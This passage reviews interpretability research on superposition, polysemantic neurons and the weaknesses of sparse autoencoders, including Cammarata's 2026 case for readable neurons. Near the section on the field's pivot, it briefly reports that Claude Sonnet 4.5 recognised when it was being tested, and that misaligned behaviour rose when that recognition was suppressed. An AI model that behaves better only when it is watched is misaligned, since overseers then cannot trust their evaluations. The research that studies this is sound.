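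The team tested 21 compound terms, including "social security" and "prime factors". For each one, they found single neurons that fired on the whole term but not on either word in other contexts. But on a wider range of text, the same neurons also fired on many unrelated phrases. One neuron that responded to "prime factors" also responded to "International Coven", the start of "International Covenant". In one sample of ten billion pieces of text, 16 of that neuron's 20 strongest responses were to German words beginning with "Schönhe", so someone who looked only at those 20 would have missed nearly everything else it responded to.

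The researchers then added the activations of three neurons that all responded to "social security". Each neuron also responded to other triggers, but these overlapped so little that the sum separated "social security" almost perfectly from every other combination they observed. They believed this was the first example of superposition among the neurons of a real language model. They also worked out that neurons in superposition should have large input weights and strongly negative constants, and found that pattern mostly in the first quarter of the layers.

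The result supports one part of the hypothesis, that a group of polysemantic neurons can pick out a feature that none of them picks out alone. Gurnee and colleagues pointed out that composition could produce the same result. A network might recognise "living female soccer player" from three neurons that each have one clear meaning: being alive, being female and playing soccer. A probe that reads all three would do much better than a probe that reads only one, as it would under superposition. Shi and colleagues agree that the experiment did not rule out combinations of finer features. They add that Gurnee's team never tried to show that the layer held more features than neurons, the claim that gives superposition its name.

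The study also found neurons that each seemed to have a single meaning, such as French text or code in the language Go. Switching off one French neuron increased the smallest model's loss on French text by 8%, but switching off a similar neuron in the largest model changed it by only 0.2%. So the extent to which a feature has its own neuron can vary even within one family of models.

Newer studies test superposition indirectly, through the effects it should have. Liu and colleagues predicted from a toy model that, under strong superposition, loss should be inversely proportional to the network's width, and measurements on open language models fit this. Liu and colleagues treated each vocabulary item as a feature and examined only the final stage, where the model scores possible next words. Overlap is unavoidable there because a typical vocabulary has far more items than the model has dimensions.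 Shi and colleagues point out that the analysis left out the middle layers, where interpretability researchers most want to find features.

Researchers have also linked superposition to adversarial examples, inputs altered slightly to make a network fail. If feature directions overlap, an attacker can nudge many unrelated features at once, and the small errors add up. Elhage and colleagues saw vulnerability more than triple in their toy networks as superposition formed. Shi and colleagues describe a 2026 study by Stevinson and others that supports this link in small classifiers. When Stevinson's team gave a network as many dimensions as classes, its directions became perpendicular and all 1,000 attacks failed. In larger image networks, they could show only a correlation, and they left open whether vulnerability requires superposition.

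### Four claims under one name

Researchers often run superposition together with three other claims, so that evidence for one seems to support them all.

| Claim | Content | Standing |
|---|---|---|
| Polysemanticity | Some neurons respond to inputs that look unrelated | Observed in many networks |
| Superposition | The network stores more features than it has dimensions, in overlapping directions | Shown in toy models, with partial evidence in large ones |
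| Linear representation | Features are directions | Well supported for some features, with disputed exceptions |
| Strong feature hypothesis | Readable features, each with its own direction, account for everything the network computes | Untested as a whole |

Researchers can observe polysemanticity, in which one neuron responds to unrelated features, although it depends on what they count as unrelated. Superposition would explain it, but there are other possible explanations, such as features that don't line up with individual neurons. For example, a layer might have two neurons and two features, where feature A raises both neurons equally and feature B raises one and lowers the other by the same amount. Both neurons respond to both features, but the features' directions are perpendicular, so there is no superposition.

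Bricken and colleagues found that neurons can become polysemantic without superposition, although their own method assumed superposition. They described a model with one neuron, which is either on or off, and four equally common contexts, A, B, C and D, each followed by its own word. The loss is the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gives to the correct word. If the neuron fires only for A, the model predicts A's word with certainty and otherwise gives each of the other three words a probability of 1/3, for a loss of ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If it fires for both A and B, the model always gives two words a probability of 1/2 each, and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. Training therefore favors the neuron that responds to two contexts, even though no directions overlap. The team had also trained language models in which only one neuron could be active at a time, which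 rules out superposition, and many of the neurons were still hard to interpret.

Shi and colleagues write that nobody has measured how much each of these causes contributes to polysemantic neurons in a trained model. They also report that in 2021 Bolukbasi and colleagues compared a language model's neurons with a null model, random directions. The inputs that most activated the random directions formed coherent patterns about as often as those that most activated the neurons, which is a reason for caution when relying on lists of top examples.

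Linear representation, the idea that features correspond to directions, does not imply superposition, since a network could represent every feature as a direction and still have fewer features than dimensions. The best-known evidence for linear representation is that subtracting the vector for "man" from "king" and adding "woman" gives something close to "queen", though researchers have disputed how much this shows. Probes also support it, as do experiments that change a model's behaviour by adding a direction to its activations. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey and colleagues separate a weak version, that some concepts are linear, from a strong version, that all of them are, and superposition requires only the weak version.

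The strong version has possible counterexamples. Engels and colleagues found that language models arrange the days of the week and the months of the year around circles, each in its own plane. Replacing the part of the activations in such a plane changed the models' answers to questions about days and months, so the circles play a causal role. A single direction supplies only one of the two coordinates needed to locate a point on such a circle. Shi and colleagues note that the interpretation is still contested, because several one-dimensional features that tend to occur together could also form a circle when a layer compresses them. A 2026 study of how a model counts found another curved arrangement, which a sparse dictionary split into separate pieces.

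An apparent counterexample can also disappear when someone redefines the features. Bricken and colleagues recall that one group found features that did not seem to be directions, but Neel Nanda then found another description in which the features were directions. His description improved understanding, but the case also shows why the strong version is hard to refute. Elhage and colleagues acknowledged that whether a representation is linear "depends on what you consider to be the features". They had no settled definition of a feature, and they admitted that the one they preferred, a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron, was slightly circular.

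The strong feature hypothesis goes further than any of these. A Google DeepMind researcher who was himself working on sparse autoencoders named it in 2024 to criticise it. He doubted that many people would defend it outright, but thought that their methods often assumed it. Elhage and colleagues had hoped to list every feature in a model, as a step towards showing that the model would never deceive or manipulate anyone. Such a list can support a guarantee only if it includes everything relevant that the model computes, in a form people can understand.

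Readable features may not account for everything a network computes. A procedure that repeats a step five times needs some way to keep count, and the count may not correspond to anything in the input. A person who looks only at which texts activate the direction representing that count might never work out what it is for. A chess program can also choose a move because it has searched hundreds of continuations, without storing the reason as a feature. Networks might do little of this kind of computation, but finding more readable directions would not settle whether they do, because the hypothesis also covers whatever those directions leave out. To test it, researchers would have to rebuild a model's behaviour from the listed features alone and measure how much was missing.

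## What did tests of sparse autoencoders show?

A sparse autoencoder produces a dictionary of candidate features for a language model. People can often say what a feature responds to, such as DNA sequences or legal terms, and many researchers inferred that these readable features were the units the model works with. Tests published between 2024 and 2026 undermined this inference. Dictionaries for networks with random weights often contained features that scored about as well for readability as those for trained networks, and repeated training runs produced partly different dictionaries. Some features probably match something the model uses, but researchers cannot tell which ones from the standard scores.

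### How a sparse autoencoder works

A researcher first runs a large amount of text through a trained language model and records the activations *x* at one layer for each token, which is a word or piece of a word. Bricken and colleagues collected 8 billion of these records from their layer of 512 neurons. The researcher then trains a second network, the autoencoder, to copy each record in two steps. In simplified form, an encoder works out how strongly each dictionary item is present:

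*f* = ReLU(*Ex* + *b*)

A decoder then adds up the items in those strengths to reconstruct the record:

*x̂* = *Df* + *c*

Each column of *D* is the direction of one dictionary item, *f* is the list of strengths, *E* holds the encoder's weights, and *b* and *c* are constants. Training adjusts all of these except *x* and *f* to lower the loss

‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + *λ*(*f*₁ + *f*₂ + … + *f*ₙ)

The first term is the squared error of the copy. The second is the sparsity penalty, which grows with the strength of every item in use, and *λ* sets its weight.

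Take a layer with two neurons and a dictionary of three directions, (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), and suppose an input gives the activations (3, 4). The autoencoder can rebuild them exactly as 3 of the first direction plus 4 of the second, or as 5 of the third. Both have zero squared error, but with *λ* = 0.1 the penalty is 0.7 for the pair and 0.5 for the single direction, so training favors the single direction. Training also favors a strength of 4.95 instead of the correct 5, because the change lowers the penalty by more than it raises the error. To avoid this underestimate, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, used an older design called TopK, which has no penalty and keeps only the *k* strongest directions for each token.

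### From readable items to the model's own units

In its summary of its 2023 work, Anthropic wrote that there were "better units of analysis" than neurons and that the team could now find these units, which Bricken and colleagues called features. The team was more careful in the paper itself, taking "an agnostic position" on whether models are really composed of features or features are just a convenient description, though it thought that finding similar features in different models pointed towards the first view. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023), published at about the same time, described a complete list of a model's features as an "ambitious dream", which makes sense only if there is one correct list to find, and expressed the hope that the work was a step towards that goal.

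Readability is weak evidence for such a list. *Position* (2025), a paper in favor of the method, defines an interpretable feature as one whose values correspond to the presence or absence of a single concept. That definition doesn't require the model to use the feature. Suppose the two neurons in the example belong to an image classifier, which uses the first for boats and the second for open water. Boats and open water usually appear together in holiday photographs, so the autoencoder can reduce the penalty by learning a readable item for boats at sea, even though the classifier has no such unit.

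Readable features can also come from the text. An autoencoder can find a feature for the word "span" if the network turns it into similar numbers each time, even when the network has learned nothing. A feature's description can sound right but be too broad. Gao and colleagues discuss a feature that was active at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". An earlier scoring method still gave a high score to a description that covered every use of "stop".

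### How much performance goes missing

If a dictionary captured everything a model works with, the model should still work after someone replaces its activations with the reconstruction. Researchers therefore insert *x̂* in place of *x* and measure the model's loss when it predicts the next token. They often report the result as

loss recovered = 1 − (loss with autoencoder − normal loss) / (loss with zeros − normal loss)

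where "loss with zeros" is the loss after setting all the activations at that point to zero.

Lucius Bushnaq, an interpretability researcher, argued in a forum discussion that this measure gives a false sense of scale. If a model's normal loss is 2, its loss with the autoencoder is 3, and its loss with zeros is 13, then the loss recovered is 1 − 1/11, or 91%. But guessing evenly among 50,000 tokens would give a loss of 10.8, so the baseline is worse than guessing. The rise from 2 to 3 means that the probability the model typically gives to the correct token drops from about 14% to 5%.

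The best result Bushnaq knew of came from OpenAI, where Gao and colleagues trained an autoencoder with 16 million items on GPT-4. It scored 98.2% against the zero baseline, but they put that number in a footnote because they thought it misleading. In the main text, they reported that GPT-4 with the autoencoder inserted predicted text only as well as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's computing power. Bushnaq guessed that the figure for most autoencoders would be between 1% and 10%. These figures are for one autoencoder at one layer, and someone tracing a circuit may need several at once.

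The measure stayed in use partly for consistency with earlier work. A researcher whose team had reported it in 2024 said on a forum that zero was not a great baseline, and that the team had kept it mostly to match what Anthropic had done.

A large loss of performance shows that a dictionary is incomplete, but a small loss would not show that its items are the right ones. The original neurons, used as a dictionary, reconstruct the activations perfectly. Gao and colleagues point out that an infinitely wide dictionary that uses one item at a time could, in principle, do the same. Such a dictionary would reveal nothing about the model's structure.

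### Networks with random weights

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025), Heap, Lawson and colleagues tested whether readable items depend on the model having learned anything. They trained autoencoders on Pythia language models of several sizes and on versions of those models with random weights. One version was the model before training. In two others, they replaced the trained weights with random numbers of the same mean and variance, either throughout the model or everywhere except the tables that convert between tokens and numbers.

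They also needed a control in which the method should fail, so they kept the trained weights but gave the model a new random list of numbers each time a token appeared. A repeated token such as "span" was therefore represented by different numbers each time.

For each autoencoder, the team sampled 100 items and had another language model, Llama 3.1 70B, describe what activated them. Llama then saw texts with some tokens marked and judged, from the description alone, whether the marked tokens were the ones that activated the item. Guessing gives a score of 0.5, and perfect judgment gives 1. In the largest Pythia model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the control's scores were close to 0.5. Measures of reconstruction were also often similar for trained and random networks.

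The gap between trained and random networks was wider in small models, which may explain why an earlier check had been reassuring. In 2023 Bricken and colleagues trained an autoencoder on a version of their one-layer model with random weights. It found many features for single tokens, such as "span" and "file". The researchers could make little sense of the rest, and their automated scores distinguished the random model from the trained one well.

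Heap and colleagues also found that items from trained and random networks differed in kind despite their similar scores. In trained networks, the items in later layers responded to a wider variety of tokens, as one would expect of more abstract features. In random networks, they mostly responded to one or a few tokens. An item for a single token is easy to describe, so it gets a high score even if the network has learned nothing. The first version of the paper was called *Sparse autoencoders can interpret randomly initialized transformers*. It was later retitled to identify the metrics as the problem, which fits the evidence better.

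### Dictionaries with random directions

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) randomized the autoencoder instead of the model. They began with synthetic data whose true directions they knew. Each record was a sum of about 20 out of 3,200 possible directions in a 100-dimensional space, and the autoencoders had as many items as there were directions and the correct sparsity. When some directions were common and many were rare, as researchers expect in language models, all four autoencoder designs accounted for 71% of the variance in the data. Three of them found only 7–9% of the true directions, nearly all of them common ones, while the fourth, TopK, found 43%.

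When every direction was equally common, TopK found 99.9% of the 3,200 directions. BatchTopK, a close relative that spreads its active items over a whole batch, found only 3 but still accounted for about two thirds of the variance. An autoencoder can therefore reconstruct its data fairly well while finding almost none of the right directions. The TopK result shows that the method can work under favorable conditions, and the difference between the two results shows that small differences in design matter a great deal.

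The team then trained autoencoders on a real language model, Gemma 2 2B, without letting the dictionary directions move far from their random starting points. Each direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting direction (1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular). These restricted dictionaries scored almost as well as ordinary ones on readability (0.87 against 0.90) and on picking out concepts such as sentiment (0.69 against 0.72). They scored slightly higher on editing facts (0.73 against 0.72), such as making the model place Paris in Japan while still saying that Parisians speak French.

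This restriction still leaves room for a lot of learning. A direction with a similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can also have a similarity of 0.6 to any perpendicular direction that training selects, whereas two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02. The stricter version, which kept the directions fixed, did clearly worse on some measures. It accounted for 58% of the variance, compared with 85% for an ordinary autoencoder of the same design, and scored 0.57–0.62 for editing facts, compared with 0.72–0.74. But both scored 0.70 on picking out concepts at one sparsity setting. With more than 70,000 items to choose from, one of them is likely to track a given concept by chance.

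Korznikov and colleagues are right that a high score on these tests is not enough to show that an autoencoder has found meaningful features. But their claim that random baselines "match" trained autoencoders holds mainly for the looser restriction.

### Do two runs find the same items?

If there is one correct list of features and autoencoders find it, two training runs on the same data should produce the same list. In an early check, *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024) reported that its results held across two random seeds, the numbers that determine a network's starting weights.

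Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, ran a larger test. They trained two autoencoders, each with 32,768 items, on the same layer of Pythia 160M, using the same text in the same order and changing only the random seed. An algorithm paired the items across the two dictionaries to maximize their average similarity. An item counted as shared if it had the same partner whether they compared encoder or decoder directions, with a similarity of at least 0.7 on both. In Pythia, 42% of the items were shared. In Llama 3 8B, with a dictionary of about 131,000 items, 30% were. After nine runs on Pythia, about 35% of the items in a typical dictionary appeared in none of the others.

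Some of the unshared items were easy to interpret. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Its description scored 0.87, but the most similar item in the other run had a similarity of only 0.10. Someone looking at only one dictionary could not have distinguished this item from one that appears in every run.

Differences in autoencoder design explain part of the disagreement with earlier work. Paulo and Belrose found more overlap with the original sparsity penalty than with TopK, and less overlap as dictionaries grew. They also learned from DeepMind that every autoencoder in its public Gemma Scope collection had started from the same seed. This probably contributed to another group's finding that items matched well between neighbouring layers.

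In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 autoencoders on GPT-2 and counted how often each item recurred. On average, an item had a close match in about 75% of the other runs, but few items were near that average. Many recurred almost every time, and a smaller group almost never did. Removing stable items harmed the reconstruction and the model's predictions far more than removing four times as many unstable ones. The team chose that ratio because unstable items are active less often. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of the automatic descriptions of unstable items and 11% of those of stable ones, so many unstable items apparently responded to fragments of spelling.

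As a group, the unstable items covered much the same region of the activation space in every run, so they were not just noise, but each run divided the region differently. These divisions may be like different pairs of axes that describe the same plane equally well. If so, the region is a property of the model's activations, but the individual items depend on the seed.

Stability across runs is a better sign than readability, but it is also limited because all the runs used activations from the same text. An item for "span" could appear in every run simply because the word recurs in that text.

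### Practical tasks and simple probes

In 2025, DeepMind published informal notes in which Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues reported disappointing results from testing whether sparse autoencoders help with a task that people already want done. The task was to detect harmful requests to the model Gemma 2 9B, including disguised requests known as jailbreaks. The team compared a probe that used only a few items from an autoencoder's dictionary with a linear probe trained directly on the model's activations. They predicted that the dictionary probe would do better on unfamiliar data because it would have less opportunity to pick up accidental patterns.

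They trained the probes on 4,046 examples and tested them on 3,850 from different sources, with jailbreaks that were not in the training data. The linear probe scored above 0.999 out of a possible 1 on this unfamiliar data. A probe using a single dictionary item could not fit even the training examples. A probe using about 20 items did well on familiar data but worse than the linear probe on unfamiliar data, the opposite of the prediction. Retraining the autoencoders on chat conversations closed about half the gap. A linear probe given only the autoencoder's reconstruction scored 0.04–0.05 lower on unfamiliar data, so the autoencoder had discarded some of the relevant information.

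The autoencoder did help the team find a flaw in the data. Some of its items showed that only the harmless examples contained questions. The team corrected this before training the probes, so the linear probe also benefited from the autoencoder.

Smith and colleagues acknowledge that their result does not show what went wrong. The dictionary may have missed the right concepts, or "harmful intent" may not be a simple combination of the concepts a model uses, in which case even a perfect dictionary would perform worse than a probe. The test is therefore good evidence about how useful the dictionary is, but much weaker evidence about whether its items are the model's units.

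Other groups found much the same. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) compared the two kinds of probe on many datasets in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* and found that dictionary items seldom had an advantage. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, they called their results "substantially more negative" than those they had posted a few months before. Two members of the group, Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, also worked on the DeepMind notes, so the two studies are not fully independent. Apollo Research, a safety organisation, found linear probes better at detecting deception. But a study from Anthropic found autoencoders slightly better at detecting misuse of biology.

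### What the replies answer

Defenders of the method say that particular items can be real even when average scores fail. Heap and colleagues agree, and their finding about abstract items in later layers supports this. The argument is a good answer to the comparison with random networks and to the readability scores of random dictionaries. But it gives up the original inference, since researchers then need other evidence to know which readable items to trust. It also doesn't explain why different seeds give different items, or why so much performance is lost.

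Another defence is that autoencoders are useful for exploration, as *Position* argues in its subtitle, "Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns". A probe needs labelled examples of a concept the researcher already has in mind, while a dictionary may suggest something nobody thought to look for. This largely answers the objection from DeepMind's test, where the target was known in advance. Differences between seeds are also less worrying, because a source of ideas does not have to give the same ones every time. The main evidence against this defence comes from Kantamneni and colleagues, who found that simpler methods were about as good at uncovering accidental patterns in data. An idea from a dictionary is also still a conjecture, and needs a test that does not rely on the dictionary.

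Better designs address some of the problems that the tests found. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled items from many runs and kept those that recurred most. The resulting dictionaries were more stable and reconstructed the activations about as well as before. This directly addresses Paulo and Belrose's finding, though so far only for GPT-2, a small and old model. *Low-Rank Adapting Models for SAEs* (2025) adjusts the language model to fit the autoencoder, which cut the loss of performance by 30–55%, according to a summary by IAIFI, an institute for AI and physics. However, the adjusted model is no longer quite the one that researchers wanted to explain. Korznikov and colleagues offer their random-dictionary baselines as a standard check, and a new design could pass it by clearly beating the baselines.

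### What the field did next

DeepMind's team made basic research on autoencoders a lower priority in 2025 and speculated that the field had put too much effort into them. Around the start of December, it explained its wider change of direction in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, which Nanda (2025) presented in a talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*. The team now wants researchers to choose what it calls a "proxy task", an objective task that stands in for a real safety goal, then try the simplest methods first and measure progress on that task.

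One of the Google DeepMind team's reasons was its own experience in 2024, much of which it had spent on autoencoders, measuring progress by how well they reconstructed activations at a given sparsity. The team now says that in the first six months after *Towards Monosemanticity*, it learned little about whether autoencoders could make any activation interpretable, because nobody knew what a lower but still nonzero reconstruction error meant.

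Its main example of the new approach came from Anthropic. Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic found that the model's rate of misaligned behaviour in tests had dropped to 0%, but the model had become better at recognising when it was being tested. When researchers subtracted a direction associated with this recognition from the model's activations, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. Directions from autoencoders worked no better than directions found by simpler methods.

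One reader objected to the change, commenting that asking for a practical payoff steers people away from the open-ended work that leads to major discoveries. Another, a long-standing critic of the field, thanked Nanda for changing course openly but wrote that the outcome had been "entirely foreseeable".

DeepMind still considers autoencoders powerful for finding things nobody was looking for, and credits them with showing that models represent whether they know facts about a given person or thing. It also remains interested in using them in auditing games, where researchers try to discover a goal that others have secretly trained into a model. In June 2026, Anthropic was still developing new kinds of autoencoder, and Gerasimov's team published its more stable dictionaries.

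### How soon could researchers have known?

The table counts from October 2023, when Bricken and colleagues published their dictionaries.

| Comparison | First broad result | Delay | What it required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lost performance as lost computing power | June 2024 | 8 months | Losses of smaller models |
| Large dictionaries from different seeds | January 2025 | 15 months | Further training runs |
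| Trained and random language models of many sizes | January 2025 | 15 months | Models with random weights |
| Probes with and without dictionary items | February 2025 | 16 months | Labelled data |
| Ordinary and random dictionaries | February 2026 | 28 months | Dictionaries that training cannot change |

Researchers could have run most of these comparisons at the start, at least on a small scale. Bricken and colleagues had already trained 90 dictionaries, so training another with a different seed would have taken little extra compute. They did try random weights, but only on a single-layer model, and the scores still work in models that small. The Pythia models that Heap's team used, including their weights from before training, were public by mid-2023. Researchers had also tested saliency maps on random weights in 2018. Scoring thousands of descriptions was harder in 2023, because the efficient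 methods and open models that Heap's team used for this came out in 2024.

The random dictionaries appeared last and were among the easiest to make. Korznikov and colleagues trained each autoencoder in about 12 hours on one graphics processor. Their strictest baseline follows the usual method, except that *D* keeps its random starting values.

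## Is the 2026 case for readable neurons a correction or a new conjecture?

Researchers trained sparse autoencoders because they thought a network's own neurons were too tangled to read. In October 2026, Nick Cammarata, one of the people who first described superposition, called this a misreading. He argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the famous polysemantic neurons have ordinary explanations, and that people can now understand most neurons in large language models. Cammarata co-wrote *Zoom In* and now works at Goodfire, an interpretability startup. He labels the essay "a working hypothesis", which makes it type 2 on Latour and Woolgar's scale, but its title states the claim without qualification, which is type 4.

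The view he disputes was still standard. Two months earlier, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) had written without hedging in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* that "the basis of neurons is polysemantic".

### Two famous examples, looked at again

In 2020, Olah and colleagues wrote that neuron 4e:55 in the image classifier InceptionV1 did not respond to anything cats and cars have in common. Cammarata now says it responds to a V shape. The Chinese technology site Leiphone (雷峰网) described his evidence in *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见*. The neuron also fires on the pointed faces of foxes, jets of flame and the V-shaped spray from a fireboat, while round things such as balls and wheels reduce its activation.

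The 2020 pictures were artificial images made by feature visualization. InceptionV1 had learned from many photographs of cats and dogs, so the procedure tended to add whiskers and fur to whatever shape activated the neuron. Cammarata's newer version produces artificial images that activate the network more like real photographs do.

Flames and fireboats are useful cases because a neuron for cats and cars should not respond to them. But if Cammarata got the idea of the V from those pictures, they can't also be used to test it. Someone could instead show the neuron plain V's on a blank background, and cats and cars from angles that hide the V. The V explanation also has to account for cat legs, which were on the 2020 list.

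The other example was the circuit in which a car neuron feeds into several dog neurons. Olah and colleagues thought that later neurons could recover "car" from this mixture, but Cammarata says that none of them does. According to Leiphone, Cammarata traced the signal, ablated parts of the circuit, and concluded that the supposed dog neurons detect symmetrical objects facing the camera, such as dogs' faces and the fronts of cars. He adds that this was the only such circuit he saw and that, as far as he knows, nobody has published another.

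These are corrections in the ordinary sense. They concern particular neurons in a public model that others can examine, and they come from someone who helped make the original claims. They do not apply to the toy networks of Elhage and colleagues, where superposition certainly occurs, or to the "social security" neurons that Gurnee and colleagues found in language models.

### Fixing the messy layers

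InceptionV1's last layer had been another reason for pessimism, since early researchers could interpret almost none of its neurons. Cammarata retrained the network with architectural improvements that others had since developed, without changing its size or training data, and reports that 99–100% of the neurons in the last layer are now easy to interpret. Better tools alone do not explain the difference, because the deep layers were still messy when he retrained the original design.

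If the network had mixed unrelated things together because it ran out of neurons, a new architecture with the same number of neurons should not have stopped the mixing. This is the same kind of evidence as the noise experiment on batch normalization, because Cammarata changed one possible cause, the architecture, and held the other, the number of neurons, fixed.

Leiphone also describes an experiment in which he cut one of InceptionV1's early layers, 3b, from 480 neurons to 10 and retrained the network from scratch. If a shortage of neurons causes unrelated features to share neurons, they should have done so here. Instead, all ten neurons were readable, and they responded to a wider range of features. For example, one replaced ten separate curve detectors.

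That experiment is weaker evidence than it looks. In the toy models, features overlapped only when they were sparse. Curves appear in most photographs, so Elhage and colleagues would also have expected little superposition in such a layer. A late layer would be a harder test because it has to detect rarer things, like floppy ears. Cammarata's other comparison does include late layers. He trained versions of the improved network across a 300-fold range of sizes and found that the small ones had coarser neurons, such as one for cars in general, rather than arbitrary mixtures. That finding depends heavily on which mixtures a person considers arbitrary.

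### What would count against recursive generalization?

Cammarata explains neurons with several meanings by "recursive generalization", in which a neuron starts with one job and picks up related jobs during training, which lead to further ones. One neuron in a language model detected the letters "iy", then came to detect "diy", and ended up responding to "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw only the first and last would think they were unrelated. He traces the idea to a subsection of a 2021 paper he co-wrote on multimodal neurons.

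A person who is allowed enough steps can connect almost anything to almost anything, and a hypothesis that permits every pairing doesn't explain any of them. Leiphone's example runs from yellow rapeseed flowers, through round things and a dog in a flower field, to broccoli. If 4e:55 had not turned out to respond to a V, someone might have connected cats to cars because cats sleep on warm bonnets.

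Superposition and recursive generalization do lead to different expectations, though, as long as researchers write them down before looking.

| What to check | Expected under superposition | Expected under recursive generalization |
|---|---|---|
| Which things share a neuron | Things that seldom occur together | Things with a shared property or context |
| Order of learning | No particular order | "diy" before "do it yourself" |
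| Retraining from new random weights | New, unrelated pairings | New pairings that still make sense |
| Later neurons | Separate the things that were mixed | No need to separate them |

A neuron that responded to "do it yourself" before it responded to "diy" would count against the proposed path. Checking this requires only copies of the model saved at different points in training. Cammarata says he has watched neurons grow along this path and that the pattern holds everywhere he has looked. He also followed the least legible neurons he could find in the original InceptionV1 design and saw them spreading into "reasonable, adjacent territory".

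Judging whether a step is reasonable requires a null model. A researcher could pair one neuron's first function with another neuron's second function, mix these invented neurons with real ones, and ask people who don't know which are real to find a path between each neuron's two functions. If they succeeded as often with the invented neurons as with the real ones, finding a path would not be evidence of anything.

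In 2024, *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* compared five models trained from different random weights and found that only 1–5% of neurons consistently responded to the same inputs across them. These neurons usually had clear meanings. The low figure does not refute Cammarata, because different runs may grow different branches. A neuron is also part of its network whatever the starting weights, whereas a researcher adds an autoencoder's dictionary after training. But most neurons were specific to one training run, so nobody can cite their recurrence as evidence that they are the natural units.

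### Nine in ten neuron poles

The most quoted estimate comes from what Cammarata calls "preliminary audits" of Qwen3-32B, a language model from Alibaba. He estimates that about 90% of "neuron poles" have one main job, another 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood.

A pole is one sign of a neuron's activation. In InceptionV1 a neuron's output can't fall below zero, but neurons in many recent language models multiply two weighted sums, *g* and *u*:

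*a* = SiLU(*g*) · *u*

SiLU(*g*) is close to *g* when *g* is large and close to zero when *g* is well below zero, so *g* acts as a gate. If *g* is 3, SiLU(*g*) is about 2.86, and multiplying by *u* gives an activation of about 5.7 if *u* is 2 and −5.7 if *u* is −2. If *g* is −3, the activation is about 0.3 in size for either value of *u*. A single neuron can therefore serve one function when its activation is strongly positive and a different one when its activation is strongly negative.

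Counting by poles raises the score. A neuron that responds to boats at one pole and tax law at the other adds two clean poles to the count, even though the two topics are unrelated.

The score also depends on how far down the list of activations the judge reads. Cammarata describes a neuron that responds most strongly to the *Titanic* and more weakly to other voyages, steam engines and other technology of the period. Someone who reads only the top of the list finds one job, while someone who reads further has to decide whether steam engines are an offshoot of that job or a second one. A tool can also make a neuron appear to have extra jobs if it looks only at the text before each activation. Some of this neuron's activations seemed unrelated because they came just before the word "boat", which the tool missed.

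Cammarata acknowledges that the 90% figure is only a rough guide, and says early reviewers felt "unanchored" when he removed it. In small samples he examined more closely, about 97% of the neurons' strong activations were not arbitrary mixtures. He compares these figures with two from 2023. An OpenAI project he started had found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure, and the median neuron in Bricken and colleagues' one-layer model had scored 0 out of 14. But the models, tools and definitions all differ, so the jump to 90% does not measure how much cleaner neurons have become.

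### From essay to headline

Within about a day, coverage had dropped the essay's hedges. Leiphone ran a headline saying that AI is not a black box and that 99% of neurons are clearly visible. The 99% figure was for the last layer of an image classifier. The article also reported that an OpenAI researcher who posts as roon had called the essay an important moment in the history of science.

According to a summary in *Media Monitor* (2026) of MIT Technology Review's 19 October story on the debate, another admirer called the essay the most important AI paper of the year. Chris Potts of Stanford University thought that it was little more than a hunch and that it did not make the underlying problems any easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's workings.

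Hilton's figure and Cammarata's can both be right, because someone with a correct label for every neuron in a model would still have to work out how millions of them combine to produce an answer. Whether someone "understands" a model is also no easier to measure than whether a neuron has "one main job".

### The companion paper

The return to neurons had begun about a year before the essay. In November 2025, the research organisation Transluce released *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, which later appeared at the conference ICML. In it, Arora, Wu and colleagues found that they could describe a model's computation with about as few neurons as sparse autoencoder features. This removed one practical reason for training a sparse autoencoder before tracing circuits, though it did not require each neuron in the circuit to have a single meaning.

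Goodfire published its technical evidence on 10 November 2026 in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal et al., 2026), which Cammarata co-authored. The team studied one model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model in which a router sends each token to a few of many blocks of neurons, called experts. They listed three findings that would have counted against neurons: that neurons rarely play identifiable roles, that no short description covers the inputs that activate them, and that descriptions are too vague to predict when they activate.

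For each token in each layer, the 2026 study kept the strongest 320 of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen experts and set the other 92.2% to zero. The model's loss rose by 2.9%. For a model with a normal loss of 2, that would lower the probability it typically gives the correct token from 13.5% to 12.8%. The model's predictions therefore depend mostly on the strong activations, which is some justification for examining only the most active neurons. This does not show that neurons are readable, since a neuron could fire rarely and still respond to several unrelated things. Superposition, which can produce such neurons, works only if features are rare.

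Next, the team grouped each neuron's strong activations into "modes", based on which earlier neurons caused them and which later neurons they affected. Most neurons had one mode, or one that mattered far more than the rest. For example, a neuron for Colorado had a rare second mode for tornadoes. Grouping by cause and effect relies less on human judgment about which topics belong together. The paper also includes random directions as baselines, as Bolukbasi and colleagues had done in 2021. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are "genuinely polysemantic".

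Finally, they had AI agents write a description of each neuron and tested the descriptions in three ways:

| Test | Result | What could also pass |
|---|---|---|
| Tell passages that activate the neuron from random text | 95% accuracy | A description that is too broad, or names something that usually comes along with the real trigger |
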